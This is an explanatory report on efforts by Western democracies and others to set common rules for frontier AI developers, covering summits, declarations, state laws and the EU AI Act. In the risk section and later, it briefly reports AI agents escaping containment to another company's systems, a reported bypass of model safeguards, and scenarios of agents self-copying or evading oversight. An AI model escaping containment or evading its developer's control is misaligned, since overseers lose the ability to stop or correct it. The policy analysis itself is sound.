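# International agreement among Western democracies on rules for frontier AI developers

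## What frontier AI developers are and how governments came to seek common rules

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most have their headquarters in the United States or China, and people in nearly every country use their products. Since 2023 governments have met repeatedly to work out what duties these companies should have to the public, and have produced guidelines, codes of conduct and declarations, nearly all voluntary. Common rules would instead be duties on frontier developers that several states apply in the same or an equivalent form. The member states of the European Union already share such duties under the AI Act, but no binding agreement extends them to the United States, Britain, Canada or Japan.

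### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A general-purpose model can carry out many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code, producing images or operating a computer. Whether it is a frontier model depends on how it compares with its rivals. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), issued by the governments that met at Bletchley Park in England, describes frontier models as highly capable models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report published in November 2026, also defines the frontier by capability and deliberately sets no fixed threshold.

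A definition of this kind keeps pace with the technology, but it is awkward in a law because a company needs to know before it trains a model whether the law will cover it. Legislators therefore often use a compute threshold, which is the number of training operations above which a rule applies. This number is only a proxy for what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra computation when the model is used. The size of the training run has therefore become a less reliable proxy.

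Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organizations do it. The best public count of where models come from is in *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It covers "notable" models, which the research group Epoch AI selects by hand, and includes some that are not at the frontier. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

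| Home state | Notable models, 2025 | Main developers (notable models in 2025, where counted) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | OpenAI (19), Google (12), Anthropic (7), xAI (5), Meta (3), Nvidia (2), Microsoft, Amazon |
| China | 30 | Alibaba (11), DeepSeek (4), ByteDance (3), Moonshot (3), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (3) |
| South Korea | 5 | LG AI Research (4), Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| France | 1 | Mistral AI |
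| Canada | 1 | Cohere |
| United Kingdom | 1 | Google DeepMind works from London, but the company count puts its models under Google |
| United Arab Emirates | no figure | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |

Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter gives different counts, 59 American and 35 Chinese models, but the proportions are nearly the same. Among the allied democracies, the United States hosts nearly all the leading developers. It also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Chinese models are close behind in quality. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* put the best American model, from Anthropic, just 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

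### How a model built in one country reaches the others

Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, and most of them live outside the country where their model was trained. Developers provide their models in two ways. The more common is an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 this way. The other way is to publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that it uses to produce its output. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines. Developers cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards more easily than on a hosted service.

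The Government of the Netherlands' text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed that November, states that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". An episode from June 2026 shows how hard it is to restrict a hosted model along national lines. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans, for 18 days. The US order therefore cut off customers in every allied country, and none of those countries' governments had a formal say in it.

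### The risks that governments name

Governments discuss many harms from AI, including fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In discussions of frontier models, three dangers come up most often.

One risk is misuse in cyberattacks. Suppose someone with little training gives a model the code of a program that hospitals use and asks it to find a flaw. The model finds one and writes software to exploit it, which the attacker uses to lock patients' records and demand a ransom. The parts of this scenario already exist separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminal groups use general-purpose AI in their operations. But defenders can use the same tools to look for flaws, and it is uncertain which side gains more.

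Governments also fear that AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. For example, an amateur who keeps failing to grow a dangerous bacterium might describe the failed attempts to a model and learn what went wrong. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way, although being unable to rule it out is weaker than having evidence that it would happen. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and experts find it hard to judge how much those obstacles still hold people back.

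Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself to computers outside the company that runs it and carry on working after the company shuts down the original. Loss of control is the most disputed of the three. The February 2026 report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, but drew on evidence from before December 2025. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their containment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This fell short of loss of control, but Biometric Update reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI considered the escape an unusually clear warning of how people could lose control.

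The World Internet Conference orders the risks similarly in its Chinese-led report. It says crime and failures of critical systems are already doing real harm, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe are poorly understood and should be assessed in advance. Governments have disagreed less about which dangers to include than about what anyone should have to do about them.

### Kinds of measure, and whom each can bind

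The measures that governments propose differ above all in whom they can bind.

| Measure | What it is | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A political statement that governments or companies sign | Nobody in law; a signatory that breaks its word risks its reputation | The Bletchley Declaration |
| Standard | A technical description of how to do something | Nobody by itself; companies must follow it once a law or a contract requires it | A common method for testing whether a model can write attack software |
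| Statute | A law that a legislature passes | People and companies within that state's reach, often including foreign firms that do business there | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
| Treaty | An agreement between states under international law | The states that join; as a rule it reaches companies through those states' own laws | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
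| Audit | An outside check of whether a company follows the law or its own safety framework | A company, where a statute or contract demands the check | The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 |
| Liability | A legal duty to compensate for harm | Whoever the law makes answerable, usually after a claim in court | A developer pays a hospital for damage that its model caused |

A safety framework, which appears in the row on audits, is a developer's published account of the risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. A developer can write one voluntarily or because a statute requires it.

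If the United States and Japan signed a treaty on frontier models, OpenAI would ordinarily have no new duty until American law imposed one. EU regulations are unusual in that they apply directly to companies in all member states.

A single word can determine whether an agreement is binding. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" put controls and audits in place. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, notes that any government lawyer would strike both words from an enforceable agreement, because nobody could ever show that a signatory had broken a commitment worded that way. The commentator's team used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government. The Accord uses the firmer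 word "will" only for the companies' commitment to meet regularly on standards.

### From Hiroshima to Seoul, 2023 and 2024

The G7 (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy) acted first. At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, its leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October they announced eleven guiding principles (summarised in The National Law Review) and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The first principle asks developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, both before and after release. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) describes the code as voluntary, so companies have no legal duty to follow it.

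Two days later, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and gave developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. At the summit, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, and the participants commissioned a scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, which did not include China, backed joint work on safety testing with the leading companies.

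The Bletchley Declaration imposed no duties on its signatories, who accepted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Developers' voluntary promises also soon proved limited. Four large developers had agreed to let their models be tested before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the British institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

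Later in November 2023, 18 countries agreed on guidelines for making AI "secure by design", meaning that developers attend to security from the first stages of design instead of adding it at the end. British and American cybersecurity agencies led the drafting. *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists the agencies that endorsed the guidelines. They came from every G7 member and from countries as varied as Chile, Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation.

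The agreement is a weaker precedent than press reports of a breakthrough suggested. It was nonbinding and carried mostly general recommendations, such as monitoring systems for abuse and vetting software suppliers, The Japan Times reported. Judging by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), the text also addresses providers of any AI system rather than frontier developers in particular, and primarily those that build on models supplied or hosted by others. Still, the agreement shows that the security agencies of 18 states could settle on detailed common advice within a few months when the subject was narrow and technical.

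Companies made the most specific promises of the period at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Zhipu from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, pledged to publish safety frameworks and to name the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below that level, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Bengio welcomed the pledge and said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, but each company sets its own limits and decides whether its models have reached them.

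In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities become dangerous without safeguards. The abilities they named were giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deception or self-copying. China took part in the talks but did not sign. The ministers wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

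### The Paris summit of February 2025

France renamed that summit the AI Action Summit and broadened its agenda, giving priority to investment and energy. Krishnamurthy reported in *AI Action Summit*, for the magazine Down To Earth, that discussion of AI risks was sidelined. The closing statement called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and sustainable "for people and the planet". Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed it, including China, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

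The United States declined to sign because it was wary of regulation itself, while Britain thought the statement lacked substance. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and complained of the costs that EU internet law puts on smaller firms. A spokesman for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, objected that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, as Hallam (2025) reported for the German broadcaster DW in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Changes that satisfied one government could easily have put off the other.

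The shared thresholds promised in Seoul did not become a fixed set of limits. In September 2026, 22 political leaders issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which again proposed that governments act once a system crosses defined thresholds. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out that the text again did not specify them.

### The position in December 2026

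Binding law now exists but is piecemeal. The EU has its AI Act. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a late November survey by Tam, a lawyer, reports that Congress has passed none of the several bills before it, but that California has a statute that took effect in January 2026 and New York has one that takes effect in January 2027. The World Internet Conference examined the public arrangements of 24 countries as of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable systems for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

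Declarations on AI have increased in number faster than laws. The Paris Declaration came on 9 November, after the Call and the White House Accord in September. Later in November, The National reported, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries promised in the San Francisco Declaration to protect the technology and supply chains behind AI. Signatories of the newest text, the Dumfries House Principles, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. LaCasse described the principles on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

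As of that date, no binding international agreement specifically covers frontier developers. The closest is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that applies to AI in general. The UN General Assembly will discuss responsible AI at an informal meeting on 15 December, intended to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

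## Reasons for and against common rules among allied democracies

One explanation for the shortage of binding rules is that a strict rule burdens the state that adopts it most, while much of the benefit goes abroad. If one state makes its developers test every model for an extra month before release, those developers lose a month to foreign rivals, while the testing might prevent a cyberattack on a hospital in any country. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Each party does best by leaving the work to the others, so nobody may do it, even though all would gain.

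### A worked example with five states

Suppose that five states can each adopt a strict rule. A state that adopts it loses business and influence worth 3 units, on whatever scale its government uses. Each adoption gives all five states, including the adopter, a benefit worth 1 unit. The result for each state therefore depends partly on how many of the other four adopt the rule.

| Other states that act | Result if this state adopts the rule | Result if it stays out |
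|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

In this example, a state that adopts the rule loses 3 and gives each of the five states, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone therefore loses 2 overall, but if all five act, each gains 2. A state that stays out while the other four act gains 4. Whatever the others do, a state does better by 2 if it stays out. If all five governments reason this way, each ends up with 0 when it could have had 2.

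A promise to join does not change these payoffs, but a penalty for staying out or a payment for joining does, and it gives a state reason to join if it is worth more than 2. A state that stays out while four others act gets 4, compared with 2 if it joins. A penalty of 3 lowers the 4 to 1, which makes joining the better choice. A penalty of 1 lowers it only to 3, so the state still has no reason to join.

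If one of the five states leaves, the other four still gain 1 each. If a second leaves, the remaining three only break even. The example also assumes that the governments choose only once, but allies deal with each other for decades. If a state defects on AI, the others may be less helpful to it on trade or defence, which works as a penalty even if no treaty mentions it.

### When one country hosts most of the developers

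Unlike the five identical states in the table, the allied democracies differ from one another. Most of their leading developers are American, and so are the five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Suppose instead that one state hosts most of the developers, while the total cost stays at 15 and the total benefit at 25. The host's rule costs it 11 and gives every state a benefit of 4, because it covers most frontier models. Each of the other four states bears a cost of 1 for its own rule, which gives every state a benefit of 0.25. If all five act, each state receives a total benefit of 5, so the host has a net loss of 6 while the other four gain 4 each.

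So the host would refuse even if it were certain that the others would comply. Without the host, the other four would gain nothing overall, since each would give up 1 and receive 1. The host would gain 1 by staying out and lose 6 by joining, so bringing it in takes a payment or penalty worth more than 7. If each of the others gives the host 2, it receives 8 and all five states end with a gain of 2, as in the symmetrical case.

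Whether America's allies can offer Washington anything worth that much depends largely on their markets, and also on how dangerous the US government thinks frontier models are. A host that valued its own rule at more than 11 would adopt it alone, without a treaty or payment. Much of the argument between governments about whether to regulate is about how much the rule is worth to the host.

### Shared tests, shared expertise and influence

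Common rules could also save developers work, since one that sells in five countries with five testing laws may have to test the same model five times. The International Regulatory Strategy Group, which represents Britain's financial services industry, has asked the British government to seek a common baseline because conflicting national rules create "disproportionate compliance burdens", according to PostTrade 360's *IRSG publishes policy paper for a globally coherent approach to AI*. Its complaint covers AI law in general, not just rules for frontier developers. Common rules would save this work only if each state drops its own test when it accepts the common one.

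Few governments have the expertise to test a frontier model themselves. Britain can do so through its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. After the institute showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries wanted to learn from its work. A minister told the House of Lords that Britain also chairs an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, whose members include the United States, the EU and France (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

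All this sharing happens without common rules, but a rule could add a right to see the models. In IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claims that Britain is the only country besides the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Companies grant that access voluntarily, however, and Koopman (2026) reported in City AM's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Anthropic declined to let the institute test its latest model before release.

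Common rules can also give influence to states with few or no developers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and urges Britain to help them. An unnamed person familiar with the British government's plans told Politico that an agreement would be a huge win for those states, according to the summary in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

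But a middle power with a privileged position may not want to risk losing it. In September 2026, Britain stayed out of an initiative for global rules led by Norway and Finland and supported by more than 20 countries. The former cabinet minister Darren Jones called those countries Britain's "natural allies" and thought it should have joined. In *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Hughes reports Jones's explanation that Britain's special access to American models gives it a reason to stay aligned with Washington.

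### Amodei's plan for democratic coordination

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has set out the most widely discussed plan for coordination among democracies. It rests on Anthropic's position that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises what Amodei wrote in January 2026, that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

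Amodei's proposals grew stricter over the year. Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws, arguing that the risks were not yet clear enough for more precise rules. By June, Amodei thought this was not enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block dangerous models.

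In September, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the whole industry down in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, the democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Antitrust law complicates the second step because it restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that the US government would have to grant an exemption. It adds that the first step, the only one Anthropic took alone, lets others check Anthropic's work but does not slow the company down.

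When Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the plan in November, he gave governments a larger part in the second step. He also listed five principles for legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits on AI that builds its own successors
- pacing, which ties the advance of models to progress on safeguards

He addressed them to American lawmakers. If Congress adopted all five, the largest group of developers in the democratic world would have binding duties, but America's allies would still have no agreement with the United States or with each other.

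The speed limit illustrates the collective-action problem inside the industry. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable new model can help improve future ones. Anthropic voluntarily waits only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), while its rivals are not required to wait at all.

Amodei thinks competition can also improve companies' safety practices. He describes a "race to the top", in which recruits choose a company for its safety practices and rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. In the example, an advantage in hiring lowers the cost of acting, and a company will act alone if that cost falls below 1. Some evidence for this is that OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic made it. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports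 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

Amodei also has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could preserve its lead. This conflict of interest is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, but a weaker reason to have no rules. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

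### Would rules hand the lead to China?

President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. The worry is serious because the American lead is small. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

A wait of 60 to 90 days equals between a sixth and a half of such a lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because the wait restricts only one use of a new model and the company can continue other research, but the loss would recur with each more capable model. Other duties, such as reporting incidents or publishing a safety framework, take staff time but need not delay a model. The objection is therefore strong against limits on pace and much weaker against the other rules governments are considering.

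Amodei's reply is to slow China as well. He wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres and protect model weights from theft. The extra lead would give American companies time to be careful. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". If that is right, chips are the sensible place to apply pressure. Anthropic credits the democracies' advantage in computing power to allied as well as American innovation, so slowing China also seems to require allies to cooperate on exports.

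Others doubt that a lead of some months matters so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Factories, energy and alliances matter as well. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* goes further and argues that authoritarian rule at home does not make a state a threat to others. If these critics are right, Trump and Amodei both overrate the lead, and careful rules have smaller drawbacks than either of them supposes.

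Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead in AI, partly to buy time to manage the risks. They also want policy not to put cautious countries at a disadvantage. Common rules among allies would only partly meet the second aim, because Canada would no longer lose business to a laxer Britain, but both could still lose it to China.

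### Early mistakes and national experiments

Fist and colleagues also worry that governments may regulate badly. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, especially if the rules are counterproductive. An international agreement would make bad rules harder to fix, because a parliament can amend its own law, while amending a treaty usually requires every member's consent.

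Rules based on compute thresholds can quickly become outdated. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The amount of computation needed for a dangerous model will probably fall, so a treaty that fixed this threshold in its text would gradually fail to cover the models it was meant for. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing computation with a measure of what models can do. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly recommends that a British law leave thresholds, test methods and reporting formats to a competent authority. States could write an agreement the same way, putting the basic duties in the text and letting a technical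 body set the numbers. They would then have to trust that body, which is harder when it answers to several governments.

A related objection is that countries can learn more from trying different rules than from sharing one set. If five countries try five approaches, others can copy whichever works. The closest parallel in the current debate is the American dispute over preemption, in which a federal law would bar states from passing their own. Mowshowitz opposes it for frontier models and thinks states "must be free to respond to the situation as they see fit". Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". His reason is urgency, but this would plausibly also let governments learn from each other's laws. California's 2025 bill gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, and Anthropic's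 proposal for federal rules a year later set the same deadline.

When states adopt different rules, legislators can learn a good deal about deadlines and paperwork, because the results appear within a year or two. They can learn much less about which rule prevents a rare catastrophe, because most rules will appear to work until one fails, and the failure may harm people in states that had chosen better rules. A common minimum that states may exceed seems the best answer to the objection that common rules would prevent this learning, but once states add their own requirements, developers again face several sets of tests.

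### Rival blocs

Critics also fear that an alliance of democracies would push China to build its own. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's September plan as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Mowshowitz supports export controls on China, but in his earlier essay *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he too thought that an aggressively adversarial framing would do harm.

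Amodei can answer that his plan ends with global coordination and that its steps need not happen in strict order. The United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026, the month he published the plan. The agreement is only modest evidence for his answer, because the democracies had not yet formed an alliance for China to react to.

Amodei's plan combines model testing with export controls on chips, but it is more useful to consider them separately. Requiring American and European companies to test their models takes nothing from China, and Chinese companies could adopt the same tests. Export controls deliberately deny China chips, and they are also Amodei's answer to the fear of losing the race. The more firmly the democracies protect their lead, the safer it is for them to slow down, and the less reason China has to join them. Governments that think the lead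 matters less can avoid most of this trade-off by agreeing on testing and reporting and leaving chip controls out of the agreement.

### Whether domestic law or international agreement should come first

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to settle those principles in a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles through the G20 and then applied them at home.

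The comparison is only partly apt. In 2008 the governments already had banking laws and supervisors who could carry out an agreement, whereas Britain has no law on frontier developers. If it waits until after the summit to draft one, the rules could hardly apply before 2028. Trump has also told the United Nations that he rejects any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, so the host in the five-state example currently refuses to take part.

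Britain still has reasons to wait. A law written now might conflict with the eventual standard, and ministers would have to change it. A demanding law might also damage relations with the companies and the government that Britain relies on for early access to models.

In September the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with duties proportionate to each system's risk. MPs summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing in October to ask whether testing before release should be compulsory. The government's reply to the committee, published on 20 November, stressed the role of existing regulators, which mostly deal with AI at the point of use. A health regulator can judge a hospital's diagnostic tool, but model escapes like the one at OpenAI in July happen earlier, while a company is still testing.

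Speed is the strongest argument on Parliament's side. Anthropic made this argument in 2025 when it backed California's bill. It would have preferred a federal law, but said AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, so a partly shared set of duties has begun to form without any agreement between governments. Burnham has partly conceded the point, telling the committee that the technology might force governments to introduce safeguards before the summit.

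The collective-action argument explains why a state with many developers hesitates to act alone, but it applies less to Britain, which has few. Compulsory testing would put little burden on Britain's own industry, and the main danger is that foreign companies would withhold their models from British customers. Waiting also weakens the government's bargaining position. Officials have threatened developers with legislation if they do not open their new models to scrutiny, and the threat is less credible when the prime minister has put legislation second.

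Britain can legislate on frontier AI and seek international agreement at the same time. The Tony Blair Institute recommends a narrow bill on frontier safety alongside efforts to align it internationally, with enough detail left to regulators that domestic and international rules can be fitted together later. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) suggests a less strategic reason for the delay in legislating: the government was presenting itself as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. By early December it had set no timetable for a bill.

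## What existing laws and pledges require of developers

Britain is still deciding whether to legislate, but the EU, three American states, South Korea and Japan already have laws that affect frontier developers. Six companies have also signed the White House Accord. The state laws are similar because legislators borrowed from other states. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, according to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and rewrote it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Illinois modelled its act on both, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

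*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common state model for regulating frontier developers, whereas *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a patchwork of state laws. The states have a common model for what companies must publish, but their rules on incident deadlines and audits are closer to a patchwork.

| Law or pledge | Which developers it covers | When it applies |
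|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the EU market; the strictest duties normally begin above 10^25 operations, whatever the company's revenue | From 2 August 2025; the Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | From 1 January 2026 |
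| New York's RAISE Act | The same | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | The same | From 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, safety provisions | Developers of systems that reach 10^26 operations and meet further criteria | From 22 January 2026 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Businesses that develop or use AI, with no threshold | In full from 1 September 2025 |
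| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The six companies that signed it | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

### Which developers the laws cover

The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) match almost word for word. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A start-up with revenue of $100 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must therefore publish some basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it does not need a safety framework.

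Computation for later changes to a model counts as well. If a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 3 × 10^25 on refining the model, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 brings it under the laws. The laws do not count the computation a model uses to answer prompts.

Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are right, the laws will cover many more models without being amended.

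The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm to the EU's market or society. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. American developers have more certainty, since the 10^26 threshold alone decides whether a model is covered, but state officials are less able to correct a threshold that turns out to be wrong.

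These laws apply largely regardless of where a company is based. According to Mondaq, the state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market. A Canadian company that crossed the thresholds would have to follow the rules of Illinois and the EU, even though Canada has none of its own yet.

South Korea's act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. Japan's act has no duties specific to frontier models. It requires businesses to cooperate with government AI policy but sets no penalty for failing to do so.

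### What developers must publish or submit

| Law or pledge | Safety framework | Testing before release | External audit | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Code asks for one, which goes to the Commission's AI Office | The Act requires evaluation | No yearly audit; the Code asks for independent evaluation, with exceptions | Yes, under a general EU directive |
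| California | Large developers must publish and follow one | No compulsory test; large developers must summarise their risk assessments | None | Yes |
| New York | As in California | As in California | None | No section in the act |
| Illinois | As in California, from 2028 | As in California | Yearly, from 2028 | Yes |
| South Korea | A risk-management system; the results go to the science minister | A duty to assess risks, but no fixed test | None | None in the act |
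| Japan | None | None | None | None in the act |
| White House Accord | Internal controls instead | Monitoring during training and after release | Yes, voluntary | None |

The American laws require a safety framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's wording is a little stricter than Illinois's. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while Illinois requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one.

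These laws let each developer set its own limits, so a developer could set a very high bar for calling a model dangerous and still comply. But once it has published a framework, the developer must follow it, which makes the kind of promise companies made in Seoul a legal duty. A developer may still lower its standards if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

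Developers must also publish a transparency report no later than the day they release a new model. Smaller developers must report basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The system cards that many developers already publish can serve as the report.

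The risks that a framework must address are extreme ones. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight.
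- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model at every step does not fit any of these, however much damage the attack causes. The statutes therefore leave out much of the use of AI in cyberattacks that governments list among their main fears.

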